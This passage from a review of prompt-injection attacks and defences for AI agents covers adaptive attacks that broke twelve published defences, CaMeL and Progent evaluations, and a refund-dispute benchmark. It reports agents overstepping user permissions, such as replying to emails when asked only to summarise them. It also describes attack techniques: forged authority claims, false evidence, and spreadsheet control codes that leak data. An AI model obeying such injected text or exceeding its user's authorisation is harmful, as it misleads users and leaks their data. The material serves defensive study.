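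This kind of confinement can fail too. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, gave two examples in a talk reported by Poireault (2026) in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. In some attacks, a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the ones the attack needed. In others, the agent's own output changed the limits of its sandbox. A browser does not let an advertisement rewrite the restrictions on its own frame, and a well-built agent would need the same protection for its settings.

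Better records of where text comes from would help. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a policy could place fewer restrictions on signed documentation or on a code change from an authenticated maintainer. But a signature only establishes who wrote something. Browsers have the same limitation, and some sites have trusted a domain that served an attacker's script.

### Who may decide

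Zhang and colleagues define prompt injection by who has authority over a decision, not by whether text is an instruction. Outside content is an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. In the refund case, the buyer may describe the damage but may not set the amount, because the user has assigned that decision to the order record. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason, the buyer would be the proper source, and a false answer would be misinformation rather than an injection.

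This rule makes the comparison with SQL partly valid again, since Su and Wassermann's definition also ignores how suspicious an input looks. But their software could apply that definition with a parser, whereas authority over a refund depends on the user's request, the company's rules and the people involved. Human reviewers also find authority harder to judge than the other two conditions in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Two annotators who checked 111 draft cases agreed on authority 84.7% of the time, compared with 92.8% and 98.2% for the other conditions.

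Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian show that wording may be of little use to a classifier. They created 4,200 pairs of business emails, and the two emails in each pair differed by a single clause. In one, the clause claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to reply, and in the other it made an ordinary request. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, which read only the emails, scored AUCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance.

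The team then gave the emails to agents whose users had asked only for a summary, so that any reply was a mistake:

| Model | Replied to emails claiming authority | Replied to ordinary emails |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.0% | 49.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign, trained from it | 88.2% | 85.1% |

Training the agent to ignore injected instructions made it more likely to exceed what the user had allowed. This shows that a model can learn to resist ordinary injections without learning who may authorise an email. The result covers only one kind of task, so it does not establish that such training usually has this effect.

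Sometimes no amount of judgement is enough. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. If the agent cannot check, a true claim and a forged one look identical, and it must act with the same probability p in both cases. It then pays a forged request with probability p and refuses a genuine one with probability 1 − p:

P(pays a forged request) + P(refuses a genuine request) = p + (1 − p) = 1

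An agent that pays 90% of such requests will refuse only 10% of the genuine ones, but will also pay 90% of the forgeries. The title of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paper is stronger than this result, as they partly acknowledge. The proof applies only when the agent cannot distinguish genuine requests from forged ones, and it does not establish that such situations will always exist. A company could prevent this one by having the agent look up the approval in its expenses system.

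Databases have this problem too, since parameterised queries did not settle who may see Mary's cards. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that a complete solution to prompt injection would likewise not settle who may do what. Agents make that question harder, because a website's programmer can usually write the permission check in advance, while an agent's user may never have said who is allowed to decide.

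### What carries over to the software around the model

Both sides recommend much the same design. David C, who rejects the comparison with SQL, wants deterministic limits on what the system can do. Narisetty and colleagues, who accept it, want a deterministic monitor outside the model. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) cites the NCSC to support enforcing instruction authority outside the model. The two sides differ more over whether to promise a cure. David C warns people not to expect one, while the history of SQL encourages people to look for one.

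The comparison with SQL fails when the boundary between instructions and data is inside the model, but much of it holds for a system with a planner and a monitor. In CaMeL, the planner's program corresponds to the SQL query with placeholders, and Bob's address is a value that cannot add a step to the program.

| | Parameterised query | Markers or training inside the model | Fixed plan and monitor outside it |
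|---|---|---|---|
| When is the structure fixed? | Before the values arrive | Never, since all the text affects the output | Before the agent reads untrusted text |
| Can a value add a command? | No | Yes, though less often after training | No, unless the plan lets a value choose the next step |
| Can a wrong value do harm? | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the policy catches it |

The comparison holds less well for an agent that cannot plan everything in advance, such as one following an unfamiliar setup guide. A monitor for SQL also has a fixed language to check, whereas agents can combine tools, visit any web address and run long sequences of commands. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a gap between such actions and the policies people want to enforce. An operating system can detect that an agent is writing to a file, but not whether the text is sensitive or whether the user would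 have wanted it there. A developer can write a strict rule about recipients much more easily than a rule against sharing anything sensitive.

### The dispute in late 2026

By 2026, writers on both sides were putting more emphasis on limiting damage. Schneier and Barath Raghavan argued in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025) that prompt injection was an architectural problem and not just a matter of filtering. In January 2026 they wrote that resistance "requires fundamental advances in AI science", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The next month, *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) described injection as the first step of an attack, which gives defenders later steps to interrupt. In June, Fogel still called injection an unsolved architectural problem and recommended constraining what an injected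 agent can do. The NCSC followed its warning with advice on autonomous agents. In August, Mascellino (2026) reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the NCSC had urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much isolation is practical. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept separation for simple uses, but argue that hiding even one critical email from an agent could make its task impossible. They propose having the model reason about whether an action is appropriate while software checks the claims behind it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also accepts that agents need exceptions, such as permission to follow outside documentation, but argues that an explicit policy, not the model, must authorise each one.

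## Attackers who adapt and try again

Many published success rates for defences were measured only against static attacks, but a real attacker can revise a failed attack and send it again to the same agent or to thousands of others.

### Why a fixed test set overstates security

A fixed test set is usually a sample of attacks that worked on earlier systems. Let s(a) be the probability that attack a gets past a defence. A static test estimates an average:

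static success rate ≈ average of s(a) over the attacks in the test set

An attacker with time to search can get close to the highest s(a) of any attack they can write, and the average can be far below that maximum. A defence that stops 99% of the attacks in the test set might still fail every time against an attack that isn't in it.

The problem is worse when developers test a defence on the same kinds of attack they used to build it. Narisetty and colleagues cite Attention Tracker, a detector that monitors how a model weighs the parts of its input. It had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of the injections in another test. A simple adaptive attack got past it every time.

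Image recognition researchers had already spent years publishing defences against images altered to fool a classifier, and others broke those defences with variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that tests of language model defences are now less rigorous than tests in image recognition were a decade ago, because developers either replay old attacks or run general-purpose attack programs without adjusting them to the defence.

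### Twelve published defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported adaptive attacks on twelve defences, ten meant to stop prompt injection and two meant to stop jailbreaks. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The researchers used three kinds of automated attack, each of which repeatedly generated candidate prompts, tested them and used the results to improve them. For each defence, they chose the kind they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants. They checked the successful attacks by hand because automatic graders can count failures as successes.

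The table gives the results of the automated attacks on seven of the defences against injection.

| Defence | Method | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI's detector | Classifier | Above 90% |
| Prompt Guard | Classifier | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Google Cloud's screening service | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
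| StruQ | Training the model on separate fields for instructions and data | Every case tested |
| MELON | Running the agent a second time without the user's request | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

MELON flags an injection if the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, since a call that doesn't depend on the user's request probably came from the retrieved text. DataSentinel, the known-task detector, failed in every case. The attackers made the model perform their task instead of the user's, and it did so about as accurately as a model with no defence.

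Meta SecAlign gives the clearest comparison because its developers had also tested it on *AgentDojo*, where static attacks succeeded about 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks does not protect a model against new ones. In image recognition, the training that brought lasting robustness generated new attacks as the model learned, and it protected only against the kinds of attack it had used. OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* training also generates attacks this way, but it was not among the twelve defences, so the 96% figure does not show how well it would resist adaptive attacks.

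On a selected set of cases, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded on every case. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 123 against detectors in the strictest setting.

A defender could object that these attackers had unusual advantages. After each attempt on a detector, the search program received the detector's verdict and confidence score, which a stranger emailing a company would not normally get. The team also tested whether anyone could break each defence, not how much effort that would take, so a 90% success rate does not mean that 90% of ordinary malicious emails would get through.

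The objection is weaker for detectors that anyone can download, such as Prompt Guard and ProtectAI's, because an attacker can practise on a private copy and send the victim only the version that works. The human participants also succeeded with limited information and feedback.

Many of the successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful and no clear attempt to override the user's request. The detectors could not have caught them without flagging many more harmless texts. PIGuard resisted the attacks better than the other detectors, but in *AutoDojo*'s tests an agent using it completed far fewer legitimate tasks.

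Detectors have failed in commercial products too. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a malicious email evade Microsoft's injection classifier and leak company data.

### Why a second detector helps less than expected

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. But if they miss the same attacks, the second detector adds nothing, and 10% still get through. The result for any pair depends on how much their errors overlap:

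P(both miss) ≤ min(m₁, m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two detectors' miss rates. Detectors with similar designs and training data probably make many of the same errors. An attacker who adapts can also search for text that gets past both, so whether the attacker can find such text matters more than how much of the test set both detectors miss. Each extra detector also adds false alarms. Two detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless documents could together flag up to 2%.

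Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still got past both the model and every detector they tested, even in combination. But they consider detectors a useful part of a broader defence, because detectors are easy to deploy and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

Layers that examine different things should share fewer errors. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic says that an attack on Claude Code's auto mode would have to independently defeat both the probes that scan incoming text and the classifier that checks outgoing tool calls. Both may still fail together if the attacker needs only an action that looks like a normal part of the task.

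### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

In late 2025, the security firm Gray Swan measured how often attackers got past Claude Opus 4.5 when they could try more than once. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results for one, ten and 100 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent probability of success p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

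P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 4.7%, the formula predicts much higher rates than Gray Swan measured, especially for 100 attempts.

| Attempts | Measured | Predicted if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

A likely explanation is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose attacks never succeed against half of the targets and succeed in 10% of attempts against the other half. The overall success rate would be 5% after one attempt, 33% after ten and 50% after 100, which is fairly close to Gray Swan's results. A target that has survived many attempts is then more likely to be one of the hard ones.

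Persistence still helped attackers. In about 44% of the cases where the first ten attempts failed, one of the next 90 succeeded. A company that looked only at the single-attempt figure would have badly underestimated the risk from a patient attacker. Opus 4.5 still resisted attacks better than its competitors, some of which had attack success rates as high as 92%.

An attacker can also send the same attack to many people. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If such emails succeed 0.1% of the time, each mailing will compromise one agent on average. But the attempts are correlated, so most emails may fail everywhere while an occasional one compromises many agents at once.

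Repetition can help the defender too, because failed attempts may reveal the attacker. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding and a 48% chance of setting off an alarm that leads the operator to shut the attacker out. The attacker then succeeds before being shut out 4% of the time, since 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.48) = 0.04. If nobody acts on the alarms, 100 independent attempts give the attacker an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. This is a good reason to run a detector even if it misses some attacks, but the benefit depends on somebody responding to alarms that may be mostly false, and on the attacker not returning under another name or practising on a private copy first.

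### Results for models released in 2026

Attack success rates changed considerably during 2026 and depended on what the agent was doing. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

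By September, Anthropic's newer models did far better against fixed attacks. Gray Swan had built a benchmark of 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, choosing those that worked on many models. Against Claude Fable 5.1, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time on one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. Five of 7,124 runs ended in a successful attack. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best competing model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

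These results depend on which attacks are used. Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions did not target, because contestants tailor their attacks to the target model and those attacks work better on it. The rates also change with the benchmark. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts. In September, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the same model's rate was 4.8%. Some of the new scenarios may have been harder to defend against, and Anthropic had also changed which safeguards were active.

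Anthropic warns that fixed benchmarks can give a false sense of security, and it publishes results from an adaptive attacker called Shade. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. The table shows results for models that reason before answering. The probes are Anthropic's detectors for injected text.

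| Model | Successful attempts without probes | Scenarios breached without probes | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios breached with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the fixed benchmark but worse against Shade. On the benchmark's coding tasks, attackers got past Fable 5.1 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts, while more than 9% of Shade's single attempts succeeded. The scenarios were different, so the two figures do not measure the effect of adaptation alone. But a buyer who relied on the fixed benchmark would have chosen the model that was easier for Shade to attack.

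For Fable 5.1, the probes reduced successful attempts by 78% but breached scenarios by only 42%. An attacker with 200 attempts needs only one to succeed, so blocking most of them may still leave the target vulnerable. Successes were also concentrated in certain scenarios, as in the Opus 4.5 results. If every attempt on Fable 5.1 with probes had carried the same independent 2.05% chance of success, Shade would have breached about 39 of the 40 scenarios instead of 18.

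Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately generous to the attacker. Most real attackers do not know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and each failed attempt may expose them. But Gray Swan did not retrain Shade on the newest models, and an attacker who did might succeed more often.

Defenders have had their best results with browser agents. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each browser environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded. The company's older safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, but improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. The Decoder reported no successful attacks on browser agents using Opus 5 in 129 scenarios.

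That is a large improvement in less than a year, but the zero may not apply to an attacker who targets Opus 5 directly. In its September tests, Anthropic took browser attacks developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7 and reused them on newer models. If the July test worked the same way, it measured how well old attacks work on a newer model.

Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it included.

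### A theoretical limit on weaker filters

Better training may keep lowering these rates, but a filter with less computing power than the model it protects faces a mathematical limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no efficient filter can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The proof uses cryptographic puzzles that take a known amount of time to solve. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and find the request hidden inside it, but the filter does not. For any filter F within the time limit, the chance of flagging a harmful prompt is then almost the same as the chance of flagging a harmless one:

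| P(F flags a harmful prompt) − P(F flags a harmless prompt) | ≤ ε

Here ε is a number so small that it makes no practical difference. The first probability is the filter's recall on these attacks and the second is its false-positive rate. A filter that caught 95% of the harmful prompts in the proof would therefore also flag almost 95% of the harmless ones. More training data or a different threshold would not help.

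The theorem assumes that the puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, that the filter has less computing time than the model, and that the model can solve the puzzle and act on what it finds. It shows that such models can exist, but not that every commercial model is one of them. It also concerns requests for harmful content, so applying it to injected text in an agent's emails requires a further argument.

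A developer could avoid the theorem's limit by giving the filter as much computing power as the model, but small detectors are attractive because they need little. The theorem also does not explain most failures in published tests, where detectors missed plainly worded instructions that they had ample time to process.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. Their conclusion does not apply to a reference monitor that enforces a fixed rule, because the monitor does not have to classify the text.

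### An adaptive attack on Progent

None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke used ordinary software to enforce a policy outside the model. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a defence that does. Its software checks every tool call against the current rules, but a language model writes those rules and can update them during a task. The researchers designed an adaptive attack to get that model to permit a harmful action.

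They used tasks from three *AgentDojo* applications and ran the whole test three times. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, served as the agent and also wrote the policies.

| Application | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email and calendar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

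On average, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that making the harmful action look routine to the policy writer also made the agent less likely to carry it out. The low success rate could therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

The banking results went the other way, rising from 1.9% under the standard attack to 3.7% under the adaptive one. Narisetty and colleagues treat the rise as random variation, but it is larger than the standard deviation between runs for either the standard attack (0.7 points) or the adaptive one (1.3 points). The adaptive attack may have been slightly more effective, though the rate remained low.

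The test has several other limits. The researchers tested only eight user tasks per application on one weak model. They wrote a single attack template by hand and did not use software to improve it, whereas Nasr and colleagues did. In the email and calendar tasks, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so those tasks can't show whether it helps. Progent also lowered the agent's task success under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and an agent that does less overall may carry out fewer attacks for that reason alone. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which uses this kind of enforcement in the security tools it builds for agents, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

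Some evidence supports this. Progent's developers ran their own adaptive attacks on the policy writer with a stronger model, GPT-4o, and reported success rates between about 0.5% and 4.2%. *AgentDyn*, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, also tested Progent and CaMeL. Narisetty and colleagues say it revealed problems with how the defences assign policies and how often they block legitimate actions. Neither test matches the strength and variety of the attacks that broke the twelve defences.

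In theory, a fixed rule should still withstand repeated attacks better than a classifier. If a classifier has even a small chance of missing each new version of an attack, an attacker gains by sending more versions. If a rule forbids an action and the monitor checks every call, the action is blocked however many times the attacker tries. Progent has this advantage only while its policy stays fixed, or while a person or strict setting controls any new permissions. An attacker who can keep trying to influence the model that writes the policy may eventually get a rule that allows the attack.

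A determined attacker might also look for harmful actions that the policy already permits. Narisetty and colleagues name this as the next attack to test. The changed address in Bob's meeting notes would be one example if the policy lets the agent email anyone.

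## What separation costs and what it leaves undefended

A policy outside the model can also stop an agent from doing its job. Google DeepMind, which developed CaMeL, reported that the system completed 77% of tasks on *AgentDojo*, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, so it cost roughly three times as much to run. In late 2026, other researchers tested CaMeL or similar systems on harder tasks and attacks, and usually found much larger drops in task completion.

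### A benchmark where CaMeL completed 13% of tasks

The refund dispute described earlier comes from a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026. Its 90 cases take place in a company's office software, an open-source code project and an online marketplace. The attacker is an ordinary participant, such as a supplier or a seller, who plants false material before the agent starts work. The attacker tries to make the agent do the user's task wrongly, for example by paying the wrong amount, rather than give it a new task.

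Five models each ran the 90 tasks once without an attack and then faced 1,433 attacks, so each row of the table combines 450 clean runs and 7,165 attacked ones. DRIFT's detector is a language model that removes any text in tool results that conflicts with the user's request. ARGUS allows only actions supported by the user's request or by content it does not judge suspicious. The last column is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of tasks completed during the attacked runs.

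| Defence | Task success, no attack | Attack success | Successful attacks per 100 completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 17.0% | 20 |
| Spotlighting | 98.7% | 15.6% | 18 |
| Repeating the user's request | 98.5% | 10.4% | 12 |
| DRIFT's detector | 98.0% | 6.6% | 7 |
| ARGUS | 78.9% | 9.8% | 14 |
| Progent | 74.9% | 15.4% | 24 |
| CaMeL | 13.3% | 1.3% | 9 |

CaMeL had by far the lowest attack success rate, partly because it completed so little work, and an agent that fails before issuing any refund cannot issue a wrong one. Relative to the work it completed, CaMeL had about half as many successful attacks as the undefended agent and slightly more than DRIFT's detector.

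These figures are for Zhang and colleagues' adaptation of CaMeL. They wrote its policies themselves, labelled each field of each tool result as trusted or untrusted, and required values such as a recipient or an amount to come from trusted fields. They warn that their versions of the defences may not perform like the originals, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from CaMeL's design and how much from the adaptation. But the loss was large everywhere, with CaMeL completing 23.2% of tasks in the code project, 10.7% in the office software and 5.8% in the marketplace. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five models with CaMeL, completed 21.1%.

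### Two tests with weaker evidence about CaMeL

In 2026, Chang and colleagues also tested CaMeL on a much smaller set of 40 office tasks from *AgentDojo*, each with an attack. None of the attacks worked on GPT-5.6-Luna, even without a defence. They then had a language model rewrite the cases so that each attack concerned the same subject as the user's task, took effect only under a stated condition, and changed the content of an action or reply without adding an action. The table shows results on the rewritten cases for CaMeL and PromptArmor, a detector that uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions.

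| Model and defence | Attack success | Task success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no defence | 17.5% | 100% on the original cases |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, PromptArmor | 7.5% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 25% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, CaMeL | 2.5% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, PromptArmor | 5% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini, no defence | 45% | 70% |
| GPT-4o mini, CaMeL | 5% | 32.5% |
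| GPT-4o mini, PromptArmor | 12.5% | 75% |

Each of the 40 cases is worth 2.5 percentage points. On GPT-5.6-Luna, one attack got past CaMeL and three got past PromptArmor, which is too small a difference to rank them. Across all three models, 4 of 120 attacks got past CaMeL and 10 got past PromptArmor, though each model faced the same 40 cases. The difference in completed tasks is much clearer. On GPT-5.6-Luna, the agent completed 36 tasks with PromptArmor and 11 with CaMeL.

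PromptArmor appears to offer the better trade-off in this test, but nobody had adapted the attacks to it. Other detectors that did well against static attacks failed once attackers could revise their attempts. The paper also does not describe the policies that CaMeL enforced, so it is unclear whether different policies would have allowed more tasks.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that do software work by typing shell commands. They tried what they call a "CaMeL-style" control on five models, with 200 combinations of task and attack for each. Average attack success barely changed, from 33.7% without the control to 34.2% with it. Average task success fell from 49.4% to 40.6% on the four models for which they recorded it. Their version of Progent did worse on both measures, with 39.8% attack success and 23.0% task success.

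Nguyen and colleagues' control kept only one idea from CaMeL, a policy derived from the user's request and fixed before the agent reads anything else. They used this policy to approve or block shell commands. The control had no separate planner or quarantined model, so one model still read the untrusted text and chose the commands. Many of the attacks also asked for changes to project files, such as a different version number, and an agent needs permission to edit those files to do its work.

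The scoring may have hidden some of the benefit too. A language model read each agent's reasoning and actions, and counted the agent as compromised if it adopted the attacker's goal, even partly. An attack could therefore count as successful even if the control stopped the agent after it had decided to obey the injection. A second scorer looked for physical traces of each attack, but the paper does not give its results for these two controls. The same scoring favours training, which changes what the model decides. Meta-SecAlign cut attack success on Llama-3.3-70B from 29.6% to 7.8% in 400 cases.

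Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptations. The result is a useful warning against treating a simple gate in front of a shell as separation, but it is not much evidence about CaMeL itself.

### Why legitimate tasks fail

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much planning alone reduces task success. It tested CaMeL without security policies, so no policy could block a legitimate action. The 112 tasks came from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark on managing industrial equipment, in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. When each agent used CaMeL, task success fell by an average of 21.6 points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

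Most of the failures happened because the planner had to write its program before it saw any data. Suppose Bob wrote in his meeting notes that the document has moved to another shared drive. An ordinary agent would read this and search the other drive. CaMeL can do so only if the planner allowed for this when it wrote the program.

In several AssetOpsBench runs, a specialist agent could not find data for the machine or dates in the request and returned data for similar ones instead. The program that requested the data had no step to check for this, so it used the wrong data to answer the user when it should have stopped.

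The planner also needs a description of each tool's output format. For example, it can't reliably write a program that takes the third column of a table without a description showing that the table will have one. *AgentDojo* and AssetOpsBench do not normally describe these formats, because an ordinary agent can read the output and then decide what to do. Peters-Gill and colleagues added a full description to every tool, as CaMeL's developers had done in their own tests, and consider this a modest job that a developer does once. That is reasonable for a company's own tools, but describing the formats is harder when an agent connects to services its developer has never seen.

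Other tasks require the agent to take instructions from untrusted text. A coding agent that follows a stranger's setup guide must read the guide before it can plan the installation. *AgentDyn*, the 2026 benchmark on which Progent and CaMeL often blocked legitimate actions, focuses on such tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues, its tasks change as the agent learns more and require it to follow harmless instructions from third parties. A benchmark in which the user's request contains everything the agent needs would miss most of these failures.

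### Policies and approvals

Someone also has to write the policies. Zhang and colleagues built three environments containing 25 tools with 91 possible actions, and for CaMeL they had to decide which fields of each tool's output to trust. Progent avoids most of this work by having a language model write the rules, but the rules often did not fit. In the office software, the agent completed 43.6% of tasks with Progent and 92.1% without it.

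Progent's rules blocked few attacks in return. Two of the models, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted 116 harmful tool calls in the runs Zhang and colleagues examined in detail, and Progent blocked eight. Most of the calls used a tool the task needed, so a list of permitted tools could not stop them. Similarly, many website owners configured Content Security Policy so loosely that it gave no protection.

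A system can let some blocked tasks proceed by asking the user for permission, but users tire of being asked. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. If users approved harmful actions at the same rate because they weren't reading the requests, the requests would stop only 7% of those actions. Adding more requests to make a strict policy tolerable will probably make each request less effective.

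Even an attentive user can approve a harmful action. Chang and colleagues point out that users can judge only what the screen shows. An email program may display the body of a message but hide its metadata, while the agent reads both. The text may also be in an encoding that the model can read but the user can't. If an attack leaves the user's task intact, a user who checks only that the task is done will miss any added action, such as sending a copy of a report to a stranger.

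A request for approval therefore has to include the information the user needs to notice a problem. In the refund dispute, a message asking the user to approve a payment of $1,074.99 for a damaged item would look routine. The user would be much more likely to notice the problem if the message also showed the $899.99 in the order record and identified the buyer as the source of the higher figure.

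### Harm through a permitted action

The refund dispute shows how an attack can succeed without breaking a simple policy. If the agent accepts the buyer's figure, which is $175 more than the order record authorises, it calls the same tool, completes the same steps and pays the same person as it would for a correct refund, but the amount is wrong.

A rule that allows refunds would let this through, as would a rule that checks only who receives the money. A provenance label can stop it, but only if the label shows that the amount came from the buyer's evidence and the policy requires an amount from the order record. If the software gives the whole dispute file a single label, it cannot distinguish the two figures.

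Another marketplace case is harder. A buyer says a used camera does not perform as the listing promised and submits measurements. The seller submits tests that show no fault. The user asks the agent to decide whether the buyer's measurements count as evidence of a defect under the platform's rules, and to approve or deny the refund. The seller is the attacker and wants the agent to deny the refund.

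No trusted field contains the answer here. The rules are trustworthy, but the agent has to apply them to evidence from two people who both want the money. A policy that let only trusted data influence the decision would also block an honest decision. Cases like this may be one reason CaMeL completed so few marketplace tasks.

Without a defence, the seller's attacks succeeded in 8 of 60 runs. The models resisted direct orders better than false evidence. An attack that simply told the agent to deny the refund worked on none of the five models, while one that included a fake report from the manufacturer's service centre worked on three.

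### Which false claims a detector can catch

Zhang and colleagues wrote several versions of each attack that aim for the same harmful result but give the agent different reasons. Testing a detector on these versions shows which kinds of false claim it recognises.

| What the attack misrepresents | Example in the refund dispute | No defence | DRIFT's detector | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Asks for the higher refund | 15.0% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
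| The rules | Invents a policy that adds repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| The consequences | Warns that a lower refund will cause a payment dispute | 13.7% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| The available actions | Claims that the system rejects lower amounts | 19.0% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| The meaning of a record | Claims that the recorded amount leaves out repairs | 12.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| The current facts | Gives the higher figure as the authorised total | 18.6% | 12.1% | 1.3% |

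The detector stopped most attacks of the first four kinds, which tend to read like attempts to influence the agent. It was much weaker against false facts and false explanations of a record, which read like ordinary evidence. On GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completely removed 78% to 85% of the attacks on the goal, but only 26% to 34% of the last two kinds. It removed legitimate content in fewer than 5% of runs.

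Rewording the attacks did not change this pattern. The team had a language model rewrite the attacks to get past a second detector, which received the planted document but not the user's request. The rewriting cut that detector's catch rate from 98.9% to 74.3% for attacks on the goal and from 66.3% to 31.9% for false facts. DRIFT's detector remained better at catching attacks on the goal after the rewording. But nobody had optimised the attacks against DRIFT itself, so a determined attacker might do better.

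The type of detector also matters. Nguyen and colleagues put two classifiers built to moderate chatbot conversations, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, in front of their shell agents. On tasks chosen because attacks often succeeded, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defence and about 44% of the time with either classifier. DRIFT's detector had the advantage of information about what the user wanted.

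A detector could do more about false facts if it checked them. Comparing the buyer's figure with the order record would reveal a discrepancy however politely the buyer phrased the claim. But that check is closer to a policy than to a classifier, because someone has to specify which record settles the question. Zhang and colleagues suggest that detectors should also consider whether a source has the authority to decide the matter.

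### Misleading summaries

Some attacks cause harm by changing what the agent writes. Chang and colleagues give the example of a $500 invoice containing an instruction to report the total as $50. The user asked for a summary and gets one, so a reference monitor has nothing to block, as with the hotel reviews. The software could label the summary as untrusted, but any accurate summary of the same invoice would carry the same label.

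A detector might flag the instruction, but it would be much less likely to flag an invoice that only stated the wrong total. Such an invoice may contain no injection, and the user would need another source to discover the error.

In 38 of the 90 cases Zhang and colleagues built, the harm is in a message, note or other text the agent writes. Attacks in these cases succeeded 19.2% of the time without a defence, 14.0% with Progent, 6.7% with DRIFT's detector and 1.9% with CaMeL. CaMeL's low task success probably explains much of its result, since its policies covered values such as recipients and amounts rather than the wording of messages.

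Text can also trigger an action after it leaves the agent. In one attack described by Chang and colleagues, a malicious spreadsheet cell made a model include hidden control codes in its answer. When the Terminal program on a Mac processed the codes, it sent out a network request containing data from other rows, even though the agent had not used a tool to send anything. A developer can prevent this attack by removing control codes before displaying an answer, but first has to realise that displaying an answer can send data out.

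### Wrong and missing labels

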